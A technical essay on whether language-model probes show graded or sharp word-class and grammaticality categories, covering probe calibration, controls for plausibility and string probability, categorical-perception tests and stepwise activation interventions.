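Even an unseen word can have a vector that resembles those of nouns, perhaps because people mostly use it as a noun. To check for this, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on the language model's context-free initial vectors. This baseline can be strong. Pimentel and colleagues found that in English, word identity alone removed 82% of the uncertainty about a token's tag. If a gerund's score is the same with and without context, the sentence has not affected the score.

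*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to choosing probes by their selectivity. The method measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the representations, and counts the probe's complexity as part of the description length. Memorising a long list of words therefore makes the description longer. However, the result describes a whole data set, so it cannot replace checks on individual tokens.

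### Averages over several uses of a word

A word that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb can have a middling average even if every token is clear. Suppose a linear probe gives "drink" a score of −4 whenever it is a noun and +4 whenever it is a verb. Let *p* be the share of verb tokens, and let **h**_N and **h**_V be the average vectors of the noun and verb tokens. The probe's score for the average vector of the word is

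**w** · (*p***h**_V + (1 − *p*)**h**_N) + *b* = 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4.

With equal numbers of nouns and verbs, the average vector has a logit of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. It therefore lies on the border between the two classes, where there are no tokens. The probe gives each noun token a 0.018 probability of being a verb, and each verb token 0.982.

If only a quarter of the tokens are verbs, the average score is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. Averaging the token probabilities instead gives 0.26, because the logistic curve is not a straight line, and neither number is the probability for any individual use of "drink".

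As with the passive subjects, the remedy is to look at individual token scores. This is also necessary when pooling different verbs, since gerunds of "paint" might all score like verbs and gerunds of "build" like nouns.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces, as Pimentel and colleagues did, does not cause this problem, because all the pieces come from the same sentence.

### Scores that shrink towards the middle

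Strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early can shrink all of a probe's scores. Each row of the table halves the scores in the row above, with the probability of being a verb in brackets.

| Clear noun | Gerund | Clear verb |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (0.018) | 1 (0.731) | 4 (0.982) |
| −2 (0.119) | 0.5 (0.622) | 2 (0.881) |
| −1 (0.269) | 0.25 (0.562) | 1 (0.731) |

The ranking and the accuracy are the same in all three rows. A probability of 0.731 belongs to the gerund in the first row but to a clear verb in the last, so the number means little without the scores of clear examples. A more stable measure is the token's position between the average scores of clear nouns, *m*_N, and clear verbs, *m*_V:

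*r* = (*s* − *m*_N) / (*m*_V − *m*_N).

The value of *r* is 0 for an average noun and 1 for an average verb. The gerund's *r* is 0.625 in every row, because multiplying all scores by the same number does not change *r*. If *r* is close to 1, the gerund scores like an ordinary verb, even if its probability is only 0.7.

The researcher also has to check a probe's calibration to compare its probabilities with people's judgements. One way is to group held-out tokens by predicted probability and count how many in each group are verbs. Suppose the predictions for 200 tokens lie between 0.7 and 0.8 and average 0.75. If the probe is well calibrated, about 150 of the tokens should be verbs. If 190 are, the probe is underconfident.

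*Temperature scaling* can correct this by dividing every score by the same number, *T*. The researcher chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out data, then checks calibration on a separate set of tokens. In the example, a *T* of 0.25 would turn the last row of the table back into the first.

Good calibration across a corpus does not guarantee good calibration for gerunds, which make up only a small part of it. Checking gerunds separately requires soft labels from annotators who were not given a strict guideline. If a guideline tags every verbal gerund as VERB, a probe that gives these gerunds a 0.6 probability of being verbs is badly calibrated by definition.

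Refitting a neural network from different random starting weights shows how much a score depends on them. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so changing the starting weights should make almost no difference. In that case, it is more useful to vary the training sample. Researchers should report the scores from each run as well as the mean, because the mean can be 0.5 even if no run gives an intermediate score.

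### Grammaticality and string probability

A sharp category can also produce graded scores if the probe mixes it with a graded property. Suppose a probe's score is 3*G* + 2*P*, where *G* is +1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones, and *P* is the sentence's plausibility, from −2 to +2. A grammatical sentence with a plausibility of −1.5 then scores 0, so it looks borderline even though it is clearly grammatical.

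Two studies from 2026 tested whether probes for grammaticality were really detecting related properties. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, by Jane Li and Najoung Kim, used a mass-mean probe, as Lepori and colleagues did for modal categories. Its direction **θ** is the average vector of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones, and its prediction is

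*q*(grammatical | **x**) = σ(**θ** · **x**).

These probabilities are not calibrated. Doubling every vector would double both **θ** and **x** and make every score four times as large, so only the sign and order of the scores have a clear meaning.

Li and Kim tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each sentence, they took the last-layer vector of the final punctuation mark and subtracted the average vector for that mark, so that the probe could not simply distinguish full stops from question marks. They trained the probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then ran them on the 67 data sets of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump".

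They trained each probe 100 times on different random samples and compared it with probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe succeeded on a data set if its average accuracy was significantly higher than the shuffled probes', by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the data sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

These figures show how often the probes detected a difference, not how clearly they separated the sentences. A probe with 56% accuracy can count as successful if the shuffled probes are at 50%. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes trained and tested on English averaged 66.6% accuracy. If a third of clear sentences fall on the wrong side of the threshold, a single score near the threshold is weak evidence that a sentence is borderline.

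Researchers can reduce the influence of a sentence's content by comparing the two sentences in each pair instead of using a fixed threshold. Suppose a grammatical sentence scores 3 and its ungrammatical partner scores 1, while another pair scores −1 and −3. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold at 0 classifies only two of the four sentences correctly.

Li and Kim compared both measures with *string probability*, the probability that the language model assigns to the whole sentence. With a fixed threshold, the probes were generally less accurate than string probability, which was scored by the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable. Ranking pairs by probe score gave results from 13.4 points below string probability to 6.89 points above it, and larger models tended to do better. Matched sentences would allow the same comparison for gerunds.

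Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting probability alone. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the relationship in the training data, using grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. The training sentences always came from different data sets than the test sentences. A probe that learned only probability from these examples should have done no better than chance, and probably worse. But no model's accuracy dropped by more than 3.19 points, which is strong evidence that the probes do not depend mainly on string probability.

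### Plausibility and other related properties

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were detecting general acceptability, which depends on meaning as well as grammar. When they trained probes on plausible sentences, accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower on implausible test sentences than on plausible ones. Probes for grammaticality had limited overlap with other properties, such as whether a sentence is true or easy to picture. They succeeded on 11.2% of data sets about those properties, compared with 55.9% of data sets about grammaticality.

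They then removed the directions for these other properties from the probes. If **φ** is the direction for, say, plausibility, the new probe uses

**θ**′ = **θ** − [(**θ** · **φ**) / (**φ** · **φ**)] **φ**.

For example, if **θ** = (3, 1) and **φ** = (0, 2), then **θ**′ = (3, 0). A sentence at (0, 4) scores 4 under the old probe and 0 under the new one, because its old score came entirely from plausibility.

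In one version, **φ** was the average direction from 26 data sets covering plausibility, truth, imageability and similar properties. In another, it was the one of those 26 directions most similar to **θ**. Removing either made little difference to the probes' performance, except in some smaller models. As a check on the method, the researchers removed the average of 26 directions for grammaticality, and the probes could no longer separate the sentences.

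This check is weaker than it seems. Directions for grammaticality probably resemble each other, so their average should be close to **θ**, but directions for truth, plausibility and imageability may differ enough to cancel out when averaged. Each version also removed only one direction, leaving whatever the probe had learned from the others. Removing all 26 directions together would be a stricter test.

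A researcher could apply the same method to gerunds. "Painting" as an activity is more abstract than "painting" as an object, so an intermediate score might reflect concreteness instead of word class. They could find a direction for concreteness using clear nouns only, remove it from the noun–verb probe, and score the gerunds again.

How to interpret the result depends on the theory of word classes. A linguist who believes in sharp borders would treat concreteness as a separate property that the researcher should remove. On the prototype view, concreteness is part of what makes a word a good example of a noun, so removing it could erase the gradience that the theory predicts. The researcher should therefore report the scores before and after removing it.

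### A second grammaticality probe

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with a different method. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted each one by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained logistic regression probes on six models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, to distinguish the originals from the corrupted versions. For each model, they chose the layer, usually a middle one, that worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind.

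The probes did better than string probability on three English tests of grammaticality, including BLiMP. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe ranked 88% of BLiMP's pairs correctly, compared with 75% for string probability. Wang and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, whether or not the two formed a pair. This happened 79% of the time for the probe and 58% for string probability, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in content thus affect both the probe and string probability, but they affect string probability more.

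On pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "the actor won the award" and "the actor won the battle", the probes did worse than string probability. Probe scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47), even though the vectors contained information about it. A separate linear probe on the final token could explain 51% to 68% of the variation in string probability (adjusted for sentence length).

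| | Li and Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Mass-mean | Logistic regression |
| Training sentences | Examples from linguistics | Ordinary text and corrupted copies |
| Layer | Last | Best on held-out data |
| Check on string probability | Reversed its link with grammaticality in training | Measured its correlation with probe scores |
| Check on plausibility | Removed its direction; tested implausible sentences | Tested pairs that differ only in plausibility |

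Two such different methods agree, which makes it more likely that these models represent grammaticality separately from probability and plausibility. Li and Kim's check on string probability is more convincing, since a low correlation alone does not show which property the probe uses.

Neither study shows whether grammaticality is graded. Both trained and tested their probes on two labels, so a sentence with a small flaw counts the same as nonsense. As with models A and B, the results fit either two tight clusters or a continuum. A test of gradience would compare the probes' scores with people's numerical ratings, especially among sentences with the same label.

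A simpler experiment could use Wang and colleagues' corrusted sentences to compare the scores of sentences with one, two, three, four and five random insertions. If the scores fell steadily, that would show that the probe responds to how corrupted a sentence is. It would not necessarily show that grammaticality is graded, because a sentence with five definite errors is worse than a sentence with one even if both are simply ungrammatical.

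### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the saved scores and end with those that need new probes or more data. The table shows how the checks apply to a gerund that seems to score halfway between nouns and verbs.

| Order | Check | Result that counts against gradience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plot the score of every token | Tokens cluster near the clear nouns and clear verbs, with few in between |
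| 2 | Compare with clear nouns and verbs, and check calibration | Gerunds score like clear members of one class once the researcher allows for shrinkage |
| 3 | Refit with new seeds and training samples | The same token scores like a noun in some runs and like a verb in others |
| 4 | Hold out whole word types, shuffle labels within types, and try context-free vectors | The middling score disappears for unseen types, or is the same whatever the sentence |
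| 5 | Match sentences, and remove string probability, concreteness and other related properties | Gerunds move to one class, while clear nouns and verbs stay apart |

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Two separate clusters of tokens in the first check are direct evidence against borderline membership, provided the probe did not create the gap. Unstable scores in the third check show only that the probe cannot be used to tell whether membership is borderline. The fifth check is informative only if the clear nouns and verbs stay apart, because removing too much information would change the gerunds' scores whether or not the category is graded.

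## Testing for a sharp boundary inside the model

A probe may still score a gerund halfway between nouns and verbs after all these checks, but the language model may not treat it as halfway. The model's later layers could respond to the exact position on the scale, or they could respond one way to everything on the noun side and another way to everything on the verb side. To find out, researchers can measure whether a category boundary increases the distance between representations on opposite sides of it, or change a representation and see how the model's output changes.

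### Graded inputs and near-binary outputs

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models combine near-discrete and graded processing because they are trained to predict text, and language itself has both kinds of pattern. For example, a singular subject takes "is" and not "are", while the difference between "fast" and "swift" follows no firm rule.

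Neural networks can do both because they pass numbers through curves that are steep in some places and flat in others. Boleda's example is the sigmoid σ, the curve used in logistic regression. Suppose an input *z* runs from −0.5 to 0.5. With a weight of 1, the output σ(*z*) rises almost evenly from 0.38 to 0.62. With a weight of 20, the output σ(20*z*) is below 0.01 until *z* reaches −0.23 and above 0.99 once *z* passes 0.23. Training sets the weights, so the same graded input can produce a graded output or something close to a switch. (Transformers mostly use other curves, but the softmax that computes attention weights flattens at both ends in the same way.)

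This shows only what a network could learn, so Boleda turns to research on models' internal parts to see what they do learn. She counts processing as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. That part can be a neuron, an attention head, or a *circuit* (a group of connected parts).

Boleda's criterion concerns where a model handles something, not how sharply it does so. A single neuron whose value rose smoothly from nouns through gerunds to verbs would meet the criterion, even though it would be a textbook case of gradience. Two tight clusters of nouns and verbs, as in the invented model A, would fail it if the direction separating them involved every neuron in the layer. Boleda concedes that her definition is itself fuzzy.

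One of Boleda's main examples comes from *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, by Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018). They trained LSTMs, a type of network that preceded the Transformer, to translate English into five languages, and then changed the values of single neurons. An earlier version of her paper, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025), describes how changing one neuron on the word "supported" in "the committee supported the efforts of the authorities" switched the French verb from past ("a appuyé") to present ("appuie").

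A neuron can have this effect without separating the categories cleanly. The tense neuron that Bau and colleagues describe in an English–Arabic model was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". But it detected tense with an F-score of only 0.56 and was also weakly positive on nouns such as "videos". Bau and colleagues found gender harder to control than tense, and picked their examples by hand.

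The gender example is also ambiguous. Changing one neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados". The noun changed along with the gender, and "partidos" here means political parties. The neuron may have affected the choice of noun, which then required the masculine endings.

### Number and tense more than word class

Only some of the evidence in Boleda's review concerns parts of speech.

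| Evidence | Property | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet | Part of speech, sometimes combined with tense | Active on certain words |
| One neuron each in GPT-2 and another language model, WikiLM | Question words such as "which"; adverbs | Raises the probability of these words |
| Neurons in translation models | Tense, number, gender | Changes the translation |
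| Neurons in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM; a circuit in Gemma 2B | Subject–verb agreement | Contributes to the correct prediction |
| Attention heads in BERT | Relations such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant plant" | Attends to the related word |
| A circuit in GPT-2 small | Indirect objects | Contributes to the correct prediction |

The causal evidence is mostly about tense, number, agreement and syntactic relations. For parts of speech, the neurons in the second row do affect the output, but they do so by promoting a set of words, which is not evidence about a border between two classes. Boleda also cites a finding by Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) that far fewer neurons respond to function-word classes, such as determiners, than to nouns and verbs. They suggest that models spread information about nouns and verbs over more neurons. Her criterion therefore has the least support at the noun–verb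 border, which is consistent with her listing parts of speech among the fuzzy areas of language.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that most probes for number don't show whether the model uses the information. Newer work tests this and strengthens the case for number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and looked for latents that affect the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". When they removed the plural latents from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. Adding these latents to a singular subject had the opposite effect. They found similar results with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

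Latents for the singular were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that number is *privative* in the model, which means that plural nouns carry a mark and singular nouns lack it. A probe with two symmetrical classes would hide this asymmetry. It could also mistake tokens without any number for singulars, since both lack the plural mark. If the border between nouns and verbs worked this way, a probe could put a word that was neither in the unmarked class because it lacked the mark.

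They also found that only some of the latents active on plural nouns affected the verb. A probe could use all of these latents to predict number, including those the model doesn't use for agreement.

These results do not show whether number is graded in these models. Removing a latent compares only two states, on and off, and removing a graded property altogether would also change the verb the model produces.

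### A border beyond distance

Research on human perception offers a more direct test. People hear a continuous range of sounds between "b" and "p", but two sounds on opposite sides of the border are easier to tell apart than two equally different sounds on the same side. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*. The same logic applies to representations. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the representations of items *i* and *j*, and let *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ be their positions on some scale. The regression is

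*d*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| + β₂*B*ᵢⱼ + error,

where *B*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two items are on opposite sides of the border and 0 otherwise. If β₂ is zero, the border adds nothing to the distance on the scale. If β₁ is zero and β₂ is positive, only the category matters. Both can be positive, in which case there is a border on top of a continuum.

The distance term is essential because items on opposite sides of a border are usually further apart to begin with. Suppose four items sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a border between 2 and 3, and their representations are exactly as far apart as these numbers. Pairs that cross the border are 2 apart on average and the other pairs are 1 apart, even though the border has no effect of its own.

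The result also depends on the scale. The four uses of "painting" from earlier have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test scores −3, −2, 1 and 2. If a model's representations are spaced exactly like the test scores, using the scores as the scale gives a β₁ of 1 and a β₂ of 0, so there is no border effect. Using the ranks gives a β₁ of 1 and a β₂ of 2 for the same distances, because the ranks are evenly spaced and the larger step between the second and third uses is counted as a border effect. The researcher therefore has to justify the scale without using the representations, for example with people's ratings, and should check whether the border effect also appears on other reasonable scales.

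### Word senses in people

*Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) applied this logic to ambiguous words. Dictionaries list "lamb" as an animal and as meat, but some psychologists think that people have no such separate entries in their minds, only a continuous space of uses in which some contexts are closer together than others. If they are right, whether two uses of a word have the same dictionary sense should have no effect beyond that of the distance between their contexts.

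The researchers used 104 ambiguous words in four sentences each, two for each sense. Participants read a sentence such as "They liked the marinated lamb", then another with the same word, such as "They liked the roasted lamb" or "They liked the friendly lamb", and quickly decided whether each made sense. The researchers measured the distance between the two uses of a word by the angle between their BERT vectors, and took the boundaries between senses from dictionaries.

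In the first experiment, with 180 people, 89.3% of responses to the second sentence were correct when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Correct responses took an average of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds, respectively. The border predicted both speed and accuracy when the researchers controlled for distance in BERT, while distance predicted only speed when they controlled for the border. A second experiment with 187 people had the same results. Distance predicted speed even among pairs with the same sense, so people were still sensitive to differences within a category.

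The border effect might arise if people's distances were just BERT's distances stretched. Trott and Bergen tested this by choosing a cut-off, reducing BERT distances below it and increasing those above it. The best of these adjustments correlated at −0.59 and −0.62 with people's ratings of how related two uses are, hardly better than the original distances (−0.58). Adjustments based on the dictionary borders reached −0.76 and −0.77, so the dictionaries contained information about people's judgements that was missing from the BERT distances.

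This is evidence for categories in people, measured using BERT. It does not show a sharp boundary in BERT, and the failure of the cut-offs is weak evidence against one. But the angle between two vectors depends on everything they encode, so a sharp boundary that occupied only a few of BERT's dimensions could have little effect on the angle. A probe for the sense of the word might find such a boundary.

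One could apply the design to word classes by having people read "painting" as a noun and then as a gerund. The annotation guideline would supply the border term, as dictionaries did here, and the test would show whether the guideline's border affects readers beyond the effect of the difference in context.

### Numbers with one, two and three digits

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) ran the boundary test on six language models from five families, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The test used numbers, which lie on a scale but gain a digit at 10 and at 100. For the border at 10, Cacioli placed the numbers 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged each number's vectors over four sentences.

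The scale was logarithmic, so 4 and 8 are as far apart as 8 and 16. One set of predicted distances used only this scale, |log *x*ᵢ − log *x*ⱼ|. Another added 1 for every pair that crossed the border, a large increase that is roughly the distance from 4 to 11. Cacioli then calculated how well each set matched the order of the actual distances.

The table shows how much the rank correlation rose when the predictions included the border, and how much more of the variation in distances a regression explained at 10 when it included a border term. All figures are averages over the layers that Cacioli treated as primary. The last column gives the models' answers to direct questions about the number of digits.

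| Model | Rise at 10 | Rise at 100 | Extra variation explained at 10 | Answers change near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% | Not informative |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% | Yes, at 11 to 12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% | Yes, at 10 |
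| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% | No |

The border improved the match in every primary layer of all six models. An imaginary border at 15 made it worse, and one at 150 improved it by no more than 0.042, so the effect is specific to changes in the number of digits. The improvement at 10 is small for the Llama models, where distance alone already gave correlations of up to 0.93. The significance tests for the regression overstate the evidence somewhat, because the 136 pairs come from only 17 numbers.

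Across the six models, the strength of the border in the representations was unrelated to how sharply the models' answers separated the categories (correlation of −0.14). Only Gemma and Qwen gave answers that switched from one digit to two near 10. Phi had the largest border effect, but its answers showed no sign of the distinction.

The question format may have caused some of these failures. Phi also could not reliably identify the larger of two numbers, so its answers reveal little about what it represents. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral provide better evidence, because they compared numbers almost perfectly and still failed to sort them by digits. This is a reason not to replace the probe with a question when studying word classes. A model that labels "painting" a noun when asked may be repeating a grammar book, and its answer may not match how it represents the word in a sentence.

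### Borders that come from the input format

Cacioli concludes that a change in input format is enough to produce a boundary, even if the model has no knowledge of a category. In four of the models, 9 is one token and 10 is two, so the first layer receives different kinds of input on the two sides of the boundary, no matter how smoothly quantity changes.

A comparison with temperature supports this. "Hot" and "cold" are categories in language, but nothing about the written number changes at the border between them, which Cacioli put at about 22 degrees. Adding this border to the predictions made the match worse in all six models. In another test, made-up words such as "blicket" stood for positions in a sequence that the prompt spelled out. Adding a border improved the match by only 0.004 to 0.017, compared with 0.023 to 0.087 for real numbers.

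Neither comparison is decisive. People disagree about where "hot" begins, so the lack of a sharp boundary at 22 degrees is not surprising. The temperatures also ranged from −20 to 100, which introduced minus signs and a third digit that could mask other effects. Cacioli suggests testing a sharper category, such as grammatical number.

The Llama models still have the boundary, even though they store both "9" and "10" as single tokens. Cacioli takes this to mean that the change in characters is enough to produce the boundary. But a model that receives "10" as one token gets an arbitrary index rather than the characters. It must have learned the difference from how people use the two numbers in text, which is closer to learning a category than to reacting to a format.

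The warning still applies to word classes, because grammatical borders often coincide with changes in form. Many verbs end in "-ed" and many nouns in "-tion", and a rare word may split into more pieces than a common one. The "painting" phrases keep the word itself the same, but their contexts differ in form. "His careful painting" and "his carefully painting" differ in class, but also in the ending "-ly". A useful control is "his lively painting", which has the ending but remains a noun phrase. If "painting" shifts as much when "lively" replaces "careful" as when "carefully" does, the apparent border between noun and verb may be a response to the "-ly" ending.

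### Moving a representation step by step

The boundary test describes how representations are arranged. To see whether the model responds to a border, the researcher can push a representation across it and record the output. Let **v** be the probe's direction from one class to the other. The researcher replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

lets the remaining layers run as usual, and repeats this for many values of α. For grammatical number, the output could be the model's preference for "are" over "is". If the model treats the property as graded, the preference should change steadily. If there is a sharp border, it should stay flat, jump, and stay flat again.

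The choice of output measure matters because a probability can appear to jump even when the underlying change is gradual. In the table, the *log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "are" to the probability of "is", assuming that these are the only options.

| α | Log-odds, steady change | Probability of "are" | Log-odds, jump | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 0.018 | −4 | 0.018 |
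| −0.5 | −2 | 0.119 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.982 |

The probabilities form an S-shape in both columns, and only the log-odds show a straight line in the first case. Recording just the more probable word would be even worse, because that word has to switch at some point whatever happens inside the model. The push also has to come well before the last layer. A model computes each next-word score from the final vector with an almost linear operation, so a push there changes the log-odds in nearly a straight line regardless of how earlier layers treat the category.

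No published experiment appears to have traced this curve for a word class, or for any grammatical category in a Transformer. Several have made the crossing in a single step. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a number probe to adjust an LSTM's internal states during difficult sentences, and the model made far fewer agreement errors. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reflected BERT's vectors to the opposite side of a small *number subspace*, and BERT's verb forms changed accordingly. With a single direction **v** of length 1, such a reflection is

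**h**′ = **h** − α(**v** · **h**)**v**, with α = 2.

An α of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and an α of 1 removes its component along **v**. Trying the values in between would turn the reflection into a stepwise test with little extra work.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) comes closer in one respect. It reports a similar reflection in six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and adjusts the reflection's strength for each token to the minimum that reverses the choice between singular and plural verbs. This locates the point where the preference changes sign but doesn't show whether the preference changed gradually or abruptly. Bau and colleagues varied the size of a change to a number neuron, and a translation went from plural to singular as the change grew. But their output was the translation itself, which would switch at some point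 even if the model's underlying preference changed gradually.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli pushed representations along a direction from one-digit to longer numbers, at four strengths, and measured the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers is larger. At layer 5, the full push changed confidence by 0.621, about 70 times as much as random pushes of the same size. Stronger pushes had larger effects, but four strengths are too few to show whether confidence changes linearly, along a curve, or with a jump. At layer 16, where the boundary in the representations was much clearer, the full push changed confidence by only 0.018. The layer where a category is easiest to see may therefore be the wrong one for an intervention.

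### Jumps between unrelated sentences

Even a clear jump would need a control, because a model's output can jump between any two prompts that are dissimilar enough. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last vector of one prompt after the first layer, moved it in 50 steps to that of another, and measured how far the model's final vector had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed almost steadily between similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Between dissimilar prompts, it hardly moved at first, changed abruptly, and then hardly moved again. The difference in scores between the two most likely next words followed a similar pattern, so the softmax did not cause the jump.

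Jumps were also typical of 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts. They were sharper in larger models and after more training, and almost absent before training. Jumps could therefore occur between any two vectors that lead to different predictions, not only between a noun and a verb.

One of the dissimilar pairs involves a word class. The model's top prediction was "mom" after the prompt ending in "to call her" and a full stop after the one ending in "to call him". "Her" can be a determiner before a noun, as in "her mom", while "him" can only be a pronoun. But the words themselves also differ, and one pair isn't enough to tell which difference caused the jump.

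A version for nouns and verbs could use the last word of "his careful painting" and "his carefully painting". The noun makes "of" a likely next word and the gerund makes "the" likely, so the researcher would measure the log-odds of "the" against "of". The first step would be to replace the whole vector of "painting" in one phrase with its vector from the other. If this hardly changes the log-odds, later layers are probably getting the information directly from "careful" or "carefully", and smaller changes to the vector would be pointless at that layer.

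If the full replacement works, taking the same number of steps between "his careful painting" and "his lively painting" would show how the model responds within one class. It would also help to include pairs of clear nouns that are as far apart as the noun and the gerund and lead to equally different predictions. A jump only between noun and gerund would be good evidence that the model responds to a border between them. If the model's response also jumps between nouns, the effect is not specific to word classes.

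The curves should be examined one verb at a time. If the log-odds jump at α = 0.3 for "paint", 0.5 for "build" and 0.7 for "read", the average over many such verbs would rise gradually even though each verb's curve jumps. Janiak and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the steepest point of each curve before taking the median.

A straight path between two vectors can also pass through points that the model never produces from real text, as it would if gerunds lay along a curved scale. The researcher can check this by measuring how far each intermediate vector is from the nearest real one. If real gerunds lie close to the path, their log-odds are the best test of whether the log-odds curve along the path describes the model's ordinary behaviour.
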